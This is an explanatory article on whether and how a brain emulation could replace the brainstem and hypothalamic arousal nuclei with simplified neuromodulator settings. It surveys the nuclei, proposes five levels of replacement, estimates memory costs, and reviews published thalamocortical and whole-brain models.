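# Replacing the brainstem arousal system with simplified signals in brain emulations

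## What do the arousal nuclei do, and what would it mean to replace them?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. The closest attempts so far model small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes models of the roundworm *C. elegans* that reproduce basic behaviours by coupling the nervous system to a simulated body, and models of the whole adult fruit fly brain that predict how its feeding and grooming circuits respond. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse or human brain, and work on both is still at the stage of feasibility tests.

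An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define both in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from which Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions. They describe a brain with state x(t) that receives input I, follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outward behaviour O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X(t) and rule F, simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs for the same inputs, to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom loosen this standard in practice, because real brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, and no copy would track the original for long. They also allow an emulation to use different levels of detail in different parts.

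Under that allowance, a builder could reproduce the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and the thalamus, the relay at its centre, neuron by neuron, but replace the cells that keep them awake with a few numbers. By the definitions above, the result is an emulation of the forebrain attached to, at best, a simulation of the brainstem. Whether it would be conscious, and whether it would feel anything, depends a good deal on what the missing cells contributed.

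### The nuclei one by one

Those cells sit in nuclei, clusters of nerve-cell bodies, in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain. Together these nuclei make up the arousal system. The brainstem consists, from the bottom up, of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of an arousal system to 1949, when Magoun and his colleagues cut through the brainstems of cats where the pons meets the midbrain and the animals fell into something like a coma. Electrical stimulation of the reticular formation, a mesh of cells in the brainstem's core, produced signals of arousal.

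Neuroscientists have moved the boundaries of the system ever since, and none is universally accepted. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the meaning of "ascending reticular activating system" has changed. In the 1940s and 1950s it meant the reticular formation itself. By the end of the century it meant a set of chemically distinct nuclei in and around that formation. Recent work has put more emphasis on cells that release glutamate, the brain's ordinary fast excitatory transmitter.

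*Neuronal Nicotinic Receptors in Sleep-Related Epilepsy* describes two routes by which the fibres ascend. One runs to the midline and intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus, which excite the cortex widely. The other runs lower, to the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, whose cells send their own diffuse projections to the cortex and can keep it active even without input from the brainstem.

Many of the arousal cells release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. A neuromodulator often spreads through the fluid between cells and reaches many neurons at once, a process called volume transmission. The chemical travels only short distances this way. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single synaptic release stays detectable up to 20 micrometres away, with a half-life of 100 milliseconds. These systems reach widely because their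 axons branch and release the chemical at many places.

The locus coeruleus, a small bluish column of cells on each side of the upper pons, makes noradrenaline. According to *Monoaminergic Neuromodulation of Sensory Processing*, it is the cortex's only source of noradrenaline and projects to most of the brain apart from the basal ganglia, the deep structures that help to select movements. Estimates of its neuron count vary. The same review gives about 15,000 neurons per hemisphere in humans, *Progressive noradrenergic degeneration and motor cortical dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* gives about 50,000 for both sides together, and *The mechanistic link between selective vulnerability of the locus coeruleus and neurodegeneration* reports an average of 98,000 from systematic counting, in about 13 cubic millimetres.

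Cells in the locus coeruleus fire slowly, at 0.5 to 5 spikes a second in the various states of arousal and attention, according to *The Locus Coeruleus in Chronic Pain*. Tonic activity is the slow baseline rate, and phasic activity is a brief burst in response to an event, such as a sudden noise. Many of the cells release the peptides galanin and neuropeptide Y as well as noradrenaline, according to *Function of Selective Neuromodulatory Projections in the Mammalian Cerebral Cortex*, so a single "noradrenaline" setting would leave both peptides out.

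Serotonin comes from the raphe nuclei, along the midline of the brainstem. The dorsal and median raphe matter most here because they supply the forebrain. *An Update on the Role of Serotonin and its Interplay with Dopamine* gives them about 160,000 and 60,000 serotonin neurons in humans. These neurons fire a great deal during waking and fall quiet in sleep, but their role in arousal is less clear than that of noradrenaline. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which driving the dorsal raphe at 20 to 25 pulses a second woke animals, while slow activity at 3 to 5 a second made them more likely to sleep later. If that holds up, a setting that records only how much serotonin the cortex receives on average would not determine whether serotonin wakes the animal or makes it drowsy.

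Acetylcholine has two main sources. The pedunculopontine and laterodorsal tegmental nuclei, in the upper brainstem, project to the thalamus and excite cells there that promote the waking pattern of cortical activity (*Functional Neuroanatomy of the Noradrenergic Locus Coeruleus*). The nucleus basalis of Meynert, in the basal forebrain, projects directly to the cortex. In the newer evidence reviewed by Zhou and colleagues, selectively activating the brainstem acetylcholine cells mainly promotes dreaming sleep, while neighbouring glutamate-releasing cells in the same nuclei produce sustained waking. This evidence goes against the long-standing textbook view that the brainstem acetylcholine cells promote waking.

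Dopamine cells lie in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra of the midbrain, with some in the dorsal raphe. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* (Cools and Arnsten, 2021) describes two populations in monkeys. Value neurons fire more in response to events associated with reward and less when a reward fails to come. Salience neurons fire more in response to both rewarding and unpleasant events. An emulation that represented dopamine as a single number would have to use that number for both populations.

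Two smaller groups are in the hypothalamus. The tuberomammillary nucleus is the brain's only source of histamine and fires steadily through waking, though its cells also release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter that seems to promote sleep. The orexin (or hypocretin) cells in the nearby lateral hypothalamus project to most of the other arousal nuclei. *Neuronal substrates for initiation, maintenance, and structural organization of sleep/wake states* (Eban-Rothschild and de Lecea, 2017) describes orexin as the system that maintains the boundary between sleep and waking. People who lose these cells develop narcolepsy, in which sleep interrupts the day.

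Most cells in the parabrachial nucleus, in the upper pons, release glutamate. Zhou and colleagues count this nucleus, along with the glutamate cells of the pedunculopontine and laterodorsal nuclei, as the primary driver of arousal. Their review gives differing accounts of how it works. At one point they credit the projection to the basal forebrain, and at another they report that only the dorsal route, towards the thalamus, wakes the animal. Whichever route is responsible, a builder who replaces the arousal system with modulator settings alone may leave out the main drive, and would have to add a background excitatory input as well.

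All the monoamine cells (noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine and histamine) and the acetylcholine cells fire more in waking than in deep, mostly dreamless sleep. In rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the most vivid dreams occur, monoamine cells stop firing but acetylcholine cells become highly active, according to *Association of Sleep Architecture and Physiology with Depressive Disorder and Antidepressants Treatment*. Dopamine cells are probably an exception, since Dahan and colleagues, whom Eban-Rothschild and de Lecea cite, recorded prominent bursts from ventral tegmental cells during REM sleep. Orexin cells fire mostly at transitions between sleep and waking, and during waking when the surroundings change.

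### Awake, conscious, feeling

Replacing the arousal nuclei raises three separate questions: whether the emulation would be awake, whether it would be conscious, and whether it would have affect, meaning felt states that are good or bad for the subject, such as pain, pleasure, fear and mood. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because of the field's vocabulary. For instance, *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* defines wakefulness as a conscious state, but whether an awake emulation would be conscious is an open question.

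Waking in mammals can be identified by fast, low-amplitude waves in the electroencephalogram (EEG), the record of the brain's electrical activity, together with high muscle tone. An emulation could show the same waves in a computed EEG, and Sandberg and Bostrom list an awake state among the kinds of activity that a working functional emulation should produce.

Wakefulness and consciousness can occur separately in people. He and colleagues describe patients in a vegetative state as having periods of wakefulness without awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, when the locus coeruleus is silent, so rich experience is possible even with at least one arousal nucleus inactive. Researchers therefore distinguish the level of consciousness, how awake a subject is, from its contents, what the subject is aware of. Dogs, rats, cats and mice without a cortex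 still have periods of waking, according to *A Layered Control Architecture of Sleep and Arousal*. Theories of consciousness differ on whether these animals feel anything.

Conceivably, an emulation could lack affect but keep the rest, so that it sees a room, recognises a face and does arithmetic while nothing matters to it. The theories also differ on whether this is really possible.

Most of that dispute depends on the difference between an enabling condition and a constitutive part. An enabling condition is something consciousness requires but which is not part of the experience's physical basis. A constitutive part is something whose activity is part of that basis. When a choir gives a concert in a village hall, the caretaker who unlocks the door is an enabling condition, because the concert can't happen with the door locked, but turning the key is not part of the music. The altos are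 a constitutive part, because their singing is some of the music. An electronic lock could replace the caretaker without changing how the concert sounds, but replacing the altos with a steady hum at their average pitch would change it, however well everyone else sang.

If the arousal nuclei only enable experience, like the caretaker, any substitute that puts the cortex into the right state will do, and the simpler the better. If they are part of what produces the experience, like the altos, a crude substitute removes something from it even when the cortex keeps working. On an intermediate view, the firing of cells in the pons only enables experience, but the noradrenaline they release, acting on receptors in the cortex, is part of what makes an experience feel alert or fearful. A builder could then discard the nucleus but would have to reproduce its chemical effects at the right places and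 times.

### Five levels of replacement

"Replacing" can therefore mean very different things. There is no standard scale for it, so the five levels below are a working scale. Each level adds to the one before, and the locus coeruleus is the example throughout.

1. **Fixed settings.** The emulation has one number for noradrenaline. The builder gives it a waking value and leaves it there. In the simplest version the number sets the gain of every cortical neuron, that is, how steeply the neuron's output rises with its input. The emulation never sleeps and never gets a jolt of alarm. Even so, the choice of number is delicate. Cools and Arnsten report that moderate release of noradrenaline engages one type of receptor (alpha-2A) and strengthens prefrontal function, while high release engages others (alpha-1 and beta-1) and impairs it.

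2. **Settings that follow a timetable.** Noradrenaline stays high for sixteen hours, drops in dreamless sleep and goes to zero in each period of REM sleep. The emulation now has nights. But nothing that happens to it can alter the curve, so a fire alarm at noon and a quiet lunch at noon come with the same noradrenaline.

3. **Settings weighted by regional receptor density.** The same curve acts more strongly in regions with many noradrenaline receptors and more weakly elsewhere. This is more realistic, though density can mislead. Cools and Arnsten point out that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which holds things in mind, receives rather few noradrenaline and dopamine fibres, and yet in monkeys the loss of those fibres is as devastating as removal of the cortex itself. They are writing about fibres and not receptors; the caution probably carries over.

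4. **Settings driven by the emulation's own state and body.** This is the closed loop. In a living brain the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region central to fear, both send axons down to the locus coeruleus. The builder imitates this by computing the noradrenaline value, moment by moment, from activity in the emulated prefrontal cortex and amygdala and from a simulated body. A threat now raises noradrenaline, and the extra noradrenaline changes the very cortex that helped to raise it.

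5. **Simulated nuclei, cell by cell.** Some 50,000 model neurons take the place of the number. They fire tonically and in bursts, restrain their own release through receptors on their own terminals, and emit galanin and neuropeptide Y along with noradrenaline. Some of them supply the prefrontal cortex and not the motor cortex, as a subgroup of cells does in rodents.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, level 5 can be an emulation throughout. Level 4 is at best a simulation of the locus coeruleus inside an emulation of the rest, because it reproduces the nucleus's output without the cells that produce it. Levels 1 to 3 are not even simulations of the nucleus, since the real one responds to inputs and these settings do not. The line between levels 4 and 5 is blurry, because a closed-loop formula gradually becomes a coarse model of the nucleus as it gains variables for each subgroup of cells and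 each transmitter.

### Why simplify, and what it saves

The best reason to simplify the arousal system is that we don't know enough to copy it in detail. Emulation plans rest on wiring diagrams, which researchers make by slicing a chemically fixed brain and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. These images show which neurons touch but, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, very little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line a membrane. Recordings from living brains do not fill the gap, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of modulatory signals. A scan of a dead brain would also lose the modulators that were drifting between its cells, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect such losses to cause amnesia for the period just before scanning. Expansion microscopy may help, because it swells the tissue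 so that ordinary light can resolve synapses and preserves labels on specific proteins, which could include receptors.

Simplified signals are also attractive because an operator who can set the noradrenaline level directly can keep the emulation awake through a long experiment, or start the same test repeatedly from the same state. Both are harder with a simulated locus coeruleus, because its activity changes with what the emulation thinks and perceives.

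Saving computing power is a weak reason to replace the nuclei themselves. The two groups with human counts above, 98,000 noradrenaline cells (the high estimate for the locus coeruleus) and 220,000 serotonin cells, total about 320,000 neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom put the spinal cord's 13.5 million neurons at about one ten-thousandth of the brain's total, which implies a total of roughly 10¹¹. The two groups therefore make up about three neurons in every million. The spinal cord has about forty times as many neurons as the two groups, and Sandberg and Bostrom call even that a negligible extra load. The dopamine, acetylcholine, histamine, orexin and parabrachial cells would have to be very numerous to change this.

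Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, a range that covers both point models and models with five compartments. The 320,000 cells would then need about 5 to 10 gigabytes, a small part of the 288 gigabytes on the largest single graphics processor in their comparison. A locus coeruleus cell has an enormous axon and surely needs more computation and memory than an average mouse neuron, but even a hundred times these amounts would be negligible next to the requirements of the rest of the brain.

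Most of the memory is needed to represent the modulators where they are received. An emulation could track five of them (noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine, acetylcholine and histamine) as concentrations in small boxes of tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate, for a different purpose, that 1.4 × 10¹² boxes 10 micrometres across would fill the brain, and that size suits a chemical that travels about 20 micrometres. At one byte per modulator per box, this takes 7 terabytes. Because receptors differ from one synapse to the next, the emulation might instead need a separate modulatory state for every synapse. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse cortex has 523 million synapses for about 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 per neuron. At that ratio, storing one byte per modulator at every synapse in the human brain would take about 2,000 terabytes.

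| What the computer stores | Rough memory |
|---|---|
| One global number per modulator | a few bytes |
| Noradrenaline and serotonin neurons, cell by cell | 5–10 gigabytes |
| Five modulator concentrations in 10-micrometre boxes | 7 terabytes |
| One byte per modulator at every synapse | about 2,000 terabytes |
| All 10¹¹ neurons, before any of these additions | 1,500–3,000 terabytes |

These figures apply mouse numbers to a human brain and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. They also cover only memory; modulators act over seconds, so their states need updating less often than spikes do. Still, modelling release and receptors in detail increases the whole emulation's memory by anywhere from well under one per cent to roughly 100 per cent, depending on how finely receptors have to vary, while modelling the nuclei in detail adds almost nothing. A builder who is short of computing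 power therefore has a reason to simplify what modulators do in the cortex, but very little reason to leave out the cells that release them. The obstacle to level 5 is the lack of data on how those cells behave.

### How the emulation field handles neuromodulation

Sandberg and Bostrom counted about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators known at the time, and expected research on receptors with no known binding partner to reveal around fifty more transmitters. They judged that modelling all modulatory interactions is "probably crucial" for an emulation because these interactions affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. They wanted quantitative models of the interactions as well as a list of the chemicals, which is far more than a model with five global settings provides.

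Their roadmap is ambiguous, though, about whether an emulation needs modulation. It defines eleven levels of detail, unrelated to the five replacement levels above, and the modulation state of a neuron first appears at the fifth, together with ion channels and membrane currents. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between the fourth and the sixth. An emulation at the fourth level, a network of spiking neurons, would not include modulation unless its builder added settings for it by hand.

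Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap also gives a general test, scale separation, for when a simplification is safe. The fine detail of a system can be left out if the larger or slower dynamics are insensitive to it, as a computer's logic is insensitive to the exact currents in its circuits. Modulators act over seconds and spikes over milliseconds, which suggests that the arousal system might pass. Two facts are evidence against it: the nuclei also fire bursts in response to single events, and the cortex feeds back to the nuclei, so a small cortical change can alter the modulators that the whole cortex receives. The roadmap does not apply the test to the arousal system.

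Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues found neuromodulation "still largely omitted" from brain models, and listed neuromodulators among the features whose functional importance researchers understand too poorly to know which data to collect first. Their scale for grading models on neuromodulation runs from none, to a single modulator such as dopamine, to several interacting modulators, to interacting systems with feedback. It differs slightly from the five replacement levels because it grades how many modulators a model has and whether they affect one another. A model with five fixed settings could therefore score above one that simulates a single dopamine nucleus in detail. Only the top grade, with feedback, clearly requires something like replacement level 4 or 5.

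Neither document addresses whether such a model would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom list a "mind emulation", one with subjective states like the original's, as a criterion of success but then set it aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their scope. The 2025 report defines a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons, so a model could lack every nucleus of the arousal system and still qualify.

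## How do existing brain models turn neuromodulators into parameters?

Most large brain models leave out neuromodulators. Since at least 2005, models that include them have usually omitted the arousal nuclei and instead adjusted a few parameters in a simulated cortex and thalamus. They differ mainly in which parameters they adjust. Some change how leaky each cell's membrane is or how strong its synapses are, some inject an extra current into every cell, and some change how steeply a whole region's output rises with its input.

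### Three chemicals and four states

Krishnan, Chauvette and colleagues (2016), in *Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network*, moved a small network from waking through the stages of sleep by changing the levels of three chemicals. The network has 800 cells. In the cortex there are 500 pyramidal cells, which excite their targets, and 100 inhibitory cells. In the thalamus there are 100 relay cells, which send signals up to the cortex, and 100 reticular cells, which inhibit the relay cells. Each cell follows an equation for the voltage V across its membrane. For a cortical cell it is roughly:

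C × dV/dt = −(A × potassium leak) − (other leak) − (currents through voltage-sensitive channels) − (synaptic currents)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The potassium leak pulls the voltage down, away from the cell's firing threshold. Acetylcholine enters the equation through A, which is 1 in waking and rises as acetylcholine falls, so a cell with little acetylcholine leaks more and is harder to excite.

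Acetylcholine also sets the strength of the fast excitatory synapses, and less of it makes them stronger. This matches experiments in slices of brain tissue, where acetylcholine weakens many of the connections between cortical cells, although the chemical promotes waking in the intact brain.

Histamine acts on a current in the relay cells that switches on when the voltage falls and pushes it back up. The fraction of this current available at voltage V is 1/(1 + exp((V + 75 + s)/5.5)), where s is −8 millivolts in waking, −3 in N2 (the middle stage of non-REM sleep), −2 in N3 (the deepest stage) and 0 in REM sleep. The current is therefore half available at −67 millivolts in waking and at −75 in REM sleep. In a relay cell at −70 millivolts, the available fraction is 63 per cent in waking, 41 in N2, 37 in N3 and 29 in REM sleep.

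The third chemical, GABA, simply multiplies the strength of the inhibitory synapses. Most of it does not come from the arousal nuclei.

| | Waking | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine (% of waking) | 100 | 80 | 50 | 115 |
| Histamine (% of waking) | 100 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| GABA (% of waking) | 100 | 115 | 130 | 75 |
| Potassium leak, cortical cells | × 1 | × 1.25 | × 1.8 | × 0.85 |
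| Excitatory synapses onto cortical cells | × 1 | × 1.25 | × 2 | × 0.8 |
| Inhibitory synapses | × 1 | × 1.15 | × 1.3 | × 0.75 |
| Simulated rhythm | sparse, irregular firing | spindles, 7–15 Hz | slow oscillation, 0.5–1 Hz | irregular firing with brief local bursts, 7–15 Hz |

Krishnan and colleagues give acetylcholine in N3 as 50 per cent in one place and 57 per cent in another, probably because the two multipliers imply slightly different levels (1/2 is 50 per cent and 1/1.8 is 56 per cent). They also write twice that histamine rises in REM sleep, but they describe the monoamines as falling in their introduction, and their simulation sets histamine to 10 per cent, its lowest value. The simulation is right to lower histamine, because the monoamine cells stop firing in REM sleep.

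With the waking values, pyramidal cells fire two or three times a second and their average voltage shows no rhythm. The N2 values produce spindles, bursts of 7 to 15 cycles a second that recur every 3 to 10 seconds, much as they do in a sleeping brain. With the N3 values, the whole cortex alternates between an active "Up" state and a silent "Down" state about once a second or more slowly. No outside signal drives any of these rhythms. The match is weaker for the waking thalamus, where the simulated relay cells are mostly silent, possibly because the network receives no sensory input. A brief pulse of current to the relay cells did briefly increase firing in the cortex.

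This is level 2 on the replacement scale, because the modellers change the numbers at each stage.

### Which of the numbers do the work

Krishnan and colleagues then found that lowering histamine in the thalamus alone produced only small, scattered spindles. Lowering acetylcholine there as well produced spindles like those of the full model. The same changes in the cortex alone produced none.

In the step from N2 to N3, lowering acetylcholine in the cortex alone was enough to produce the slow oscillation, while all the thalamic changes together were not. The oscillation required both effects of lower acetylcholine, namely stronger excitatory synapses and extra leak. With only the stronger synapses, the cortex became active and stayed active, and with only the extra leak it went quiet. Changing GABA alone, at least within the range found in real brains, could not move the network from one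 state to another.

Using one global "arousal" number would cause problems even in this tiny network, because acetylcholine and histamine do different jobs in different places. But a builder would not need many numbers, since Krishnan and colleagues got much the same results when they had acetylcholine and histamine act on several more channels.

The network is also sensitive to small differences in its settings. In recordings from cats and mice, spindles and slow waves tend to rise and fall together. In recordings from a human patient, one went up as the other went down, with 15 of 42 electrodes showing a significant negative correlation and none a positive one. The model reproduced the animal pattern with acetylcholine at 75 per cent in deep sleep and the human pattern with it at 45 per cent. Krishnan and colleagues take this as a prediction that the species differ in acetylcholine during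 deep sleep. It is a reasonable guess, but they chose the two levels because those levels gave the right patterns, and the human data come from a single person whose surgeons were looking for the source of the patient's seizures.

The anaesthetic propofol is a more interesting test because it removes consciousness. Propofol prolongs the effect of GABA, which Krishnan and colleagues modelled by making inhibitory currents last longer. With that change alone, the network did not produce the slow waves and the 8 to 15 Hz rhythm that appear in people under the drug. It produced both when they also lowered acetylcholine and histamine to their deep-sleep levels. If the model is right, propofol works partly by turning down the arousal system, and three parameters are enough to imitate its effect on the EEG.

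Other groups have since reused this way of representing neuromodulators. Fink, Sanda and colleagues (2024), in *Python/NEURON code for simulating biophysically realistic thalamocortical dynamics during sleep*, rebuilt the network in a widely used simulation package. Simulating six minutes of activity took about 15 minutes on 128 processor cores. They list the lack of noradrenaline, serotonin and orexin as a limitation and expect adding them to be fairly easy. The programming probably would be easy, but someone would still have to decide which channels each chemical changes and by how much.

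### One current for the whole arousal system

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, went much further in simplifying. They replaced acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and the rest with a single current that flows into every simulated cell. Its strength runs from 0 to 2 microamps per square centimetre of membrane. (In their equations the sign is negative, so a more negative value means more arousal. The figures here give only the size.)

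In the simplest version of the model neuron, the resting voltage is −67 millivolts, the cell fires at about −48, and the leak conductance is 0.1 millisiemens per square centimetre. A steady current shifts the voltage by the current divided by the conductance, so a current of 1 microamp per square centimetre raises it by 10 millivolts, to −57. The cell needs a rise of about 19 millivolts to fire, and so a current of about 1.9. A smaller current doesn't make the cell fire by itself, but it reduces the input needed from elsewhere.

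Dehaene and Changeux also gave their cells a pair of currents that make the voltage oscillate by itself. A single cell began to oscillate, at 30 to 35 cycles a second, when the arousal current reached about 1.1, and started to fire at about 1.7. They connected 120 cells into a column, a small block of cortex with its matching piece of thalamus. The column began to oscillate at an arousal current of about 0.8 and to fire at about 0.9, because the cells differ slightly and the most excitable ones start first.

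Spontaneous activity starts at its full frequency as soon as the current crosses the threshold, but its amplitude grows from zero, in proportion to the square root of the distance above the threshold. This is called a supercritical Hopf bifurcation. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that it explains why waking up can feel like crossing a line even though there are degrees of drowsiness. The threshold does not depend much on the oscillating cells. When Dehaene and Changeux replaced these cells with simpler ones that only fired at random, the column still produced a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second, because a signal takes roughly 25 milliseconds to travel from thalamus to cortex and back.

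Next they linked eight columns into a hierarchy of four areas and gave the lowest area a brief stimulus. If the stimulus was long enough, activity climbed to the top, came back down and kept all four areas firing together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. They call this ignition. The model illustrates the workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that a stimulus becomes conscious at ignition.

The arousal current sets how easily ignition happens:

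| Arousal current | What happens |
|---|---|
| Well below 0.6 | No stimulus causes ignition, however long or strong |
| 0.6 | Stimuli longer than 30 milliseconds cause ignition, though the cortex is otherwise quiet |
| 0.8 | 15 milliseconds is enough |
| 1.0 | 5 milliseconds can be enough |
| Above 1.2 | Ignitions follow one another without any stimulus |

At the top of this range, more arousal does not improve perception, because a new stimulus that arrives during a spontaneous ignition passes through the lower areas and then dies out. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to see something obvious. They compare the state at 0.6, more tentatively, with the minimally conscious state, in which brain-injured patients show signs of awareness that come and go.

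Dehaene and Changeux's model is a clear case of level 1 because they set the current before each run and keep it fixed. They did not try to produce sleep rhythms, and a single current could hardly have produced the sequence in the Krishnan model, in which REM sleep combines high acetylcholine with almost no histamine.

### Gain

In models of the whole brain, the usual substitute for a neuromodulator is gain. These models do not simulate single cells. They treat each region as one unit with an average voltage and turn that voltage into an output with an S-shaped curve:

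S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x − m)))

Here x is the region's voltage, m is the midpoint of the curve and g is the gain. At the midpoint the output is always 0.5, and the slope there is g/4. The effect of the gain is easiest to see by comparing a region one unit above its midpoint with a region one unit below it:

| Gain g | Output at x − m = +1 | Output at x − m = −1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
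| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Raising the gain makes strong activity stronger and weak activity weaker, whereas the arousal current in the Dehaene and Changeux model pushes every cell in the same direction. At a gain of zero the curve is flat, so every region sends out 0.5 whatever its activity and passes no information to the others.

Shine, Aburn and colleagues (2018), in *The modulation of neural gain facilitates a transition*, used this curve to imitate the locus coeruleus. Their model has 76 regions, each a simple oscillator, connected according to a map of the fibres in the macaque brain. They varied the gain between 0 and 1, so the last row of the table lies outside their range. They separately varied excitability, a number that multiplies the total input a region receives. They gave all regions the same values because the locus coeruleus projects so widely,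 which makes this another level 1 model.

Shine and colleagues measured how closely the 76 regions oscillated in step by treating the phase of each region's oscillation as an arrow of length 1 and averaging the arrows. The length of the average is 1 if all the regions are in step and close to 0 if their phases are scattered. As the gain rose, this length jumped abruptly at a certain point, and the network went from irregular activity, driven mostly by noise, to large synchronised oscillations.

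Integration changed with the jump in synchrony. Shine and colleagues converted the activity into the slow blood-oxygen signal that a brain scanner measures, sorted the regions into modules that fluctuate together, and measured how evenly each region's connections were spread across modules. A region whose connections all stay in its own module scores 0, and one that divides them equally among four modules scores 0.75. Average scores were higher on the synchronised side of the jump, but the increase was statistically modest (p = 0.01). The opposite measure, how cleanly the network splits into modules, fell much more clearly. The change in integration was somewhat less abrupt than the change in synchrony.

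Every region in this model had the same gain setting, but the 22 most interconnected regions, many of them frontal and parietal, showed the greatest effective gain near the jump. A region's effective gain depends on how much of its input falls on the steep part of the curve, which depends on its connections. A single global gain setting in an emulation can therefore still affect regions differently.

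Li, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Transitions in information processing dynamics at the whole-brain network level*, used the same model to study how the jump affects information flow. Below the jump, a region's own past best predicted its next state. Above it, the recent past of other regions added the most to the prediction. On this account, a small change in gain moves the brain between holding information locally and passing it between regions.

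However, the result depends on details that have little to do with noradrenaline. *Cholinergic neuromodulation of inhibitory interneurons facilitates functional integration in whole-brain models* (Coronel-Oliveros, Cofré and Orio, 2021) uses a human wiring map with 90 regions and models each region more realistically, with pyramidal cells, excitatory interneurons and inhibitory interneurons. It represents noradrenaline as the slope of the curve and acetylcholine as two numbers. One number sets the strength of the connections between regions, and the other sets the strength of a connection from inhibitory to excitatory interneurons, which dampens the local feedback within a region. With the second number at zero, no combination of the others produced integration. At 0.4, the model reproduced the pattern that Shine and colleagues had found.

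In this model, the noradrenaline setting has its effect only if acetylcholine is acting on the inhibitory cells. A builder therefore could not tune the two separately and expect the result to hold when both are active.

Acetylcholine weakens excitatory synapses in the Krishnan model but strengthens excitation between regions in the Coronel-Oliveros model. The two claims may be compatible, because they concern different connections and both models have acetylcholine reduce excitatory feedback within a local patch of cortex. But someone building an emulation who assumed that acetylcholine does the same thing in both models would strengthen some synapses that should be weakened, or the reverse.

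### Adaptation, and two kinds of change

Spike-frequency adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to fire more slowly the longer it has been firing, is another candidate for the sleep–wake setting. Modellers usually represent it as a current, w, that reduces firing, increases by a fixed amount b with every spike, and then decays. When b is large, the current builds up in an active cortex until firing stops, then decays until firing resumes, which produces something like the slow oscillation of deep sleep. When b is small, the cortex stays active, as in waking. Acetylcholine reduces adaptation in real neurons, so some whole-brain models switch between sleep and waking by changing b.

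The Dehaene and Changeux model already includes adaptation, which ends each ignition. Without adaptation, an ignited state lasted more or less forever.

The Krishnan model gives some reason to doubt that b is the main switch. Its richer version includes the potassium currents that commonly cause adaptation. When Krishnan and colleagues let the neuromodulators act on these and on a persistent sodium current, but held the leak, the synapses and the histamine-sensitive current at their waking values, the network did not change state. This suggests that several parameters can serve as the sleep setting, depending on what else the model includes. It doesn't refute the models based on adaptation, since their cells are built differently and their range of b may be much wider.

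In 2025, Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe collected published recordings of seven types of neuron from humans and rodents, with and without one of five neuromodulators, and fitted the same adapting neuron model to each case. *A new modelling framework reveals how neuromodulators reshape brain activity*, an article from the European brain-simulation platform EBRAINS, describes the work. Carannante says in the article that a neuromodulator either switches a neuron into a different firing pattern or scales its existing one.

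This is encouraging for emulation because it implies that a builder can represent a neuromodulator as a shift in a neuron's parameters, but the shift may differ between neurons. Five neuromodulators and seven cell types already make 35 possible pairs, and the human brain has far more than seven types of neuron.

### Receptor maps and feedback

A receptor map lets a model vary a parameter between regions without adding many free numbers. For example, the gain in a region can be set to 1 + sR, where R is the region's receptor density as a fraction of the highest density anywhere. The modeller chooses only s, and the map supplies R for each region. With s = 0.5, a region at a fifth of the highest density gets a gain of 1.1, and one at four fifths gets 1.4. For an input one unit above the midpoint of the S-shaped curve, their outputs are 0.75 and 0.80.

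Deco and colleagues used a receptor-weighted model in 2018 to study the effects of LSD, which acts on serotonin receptors. Coronel (2025), in *Noradrenaline and acetylcholine shape functional connectivity organization of NREM substages*, applied the idea to sleep, using brain scans of healthy people as they fell asleep. Activity in the locus coeruleus became less closely linked to activity in the cortex in N2 and N3, as did activity in the basal forebrain in N3. The network as a whole became more integrated in N1, the lightest stage, and more segregated in N3. Coronel fitted a whole-brain model to these scans by adjusting the coupling between regions, to represent acetylcholine, and the slope of the curve, to represent noradrenaline. The model weighted both parameters by region, using a map of how receptive each region is. Coronel concluded that these regional differences are key to explaining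 how the two chemicals affect connectivity.

This is fairly direct evidence that level 3 does better than a uniform setting, at least for reproducing scans of people falling asleep. It doesn't show how much better, or whether the difference would matter to the sleeper.

The models described so far include only the chemical's effect on the cortex. In 2020, Kringelbach and colleagues published a whole-brain model in which neural activity and neurotransmitter levels affect each other. This meets most of the requirements for level 4, but only for one neurotransmitter system and without a simulated body.

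| Model | What replaces the arousal system | Replacement level |
|---|---|---|
| Dehaene and Changeux | One current into every cell | 1 |
| Shine and colleagues | One gain and one excitability for all regions | 1 |
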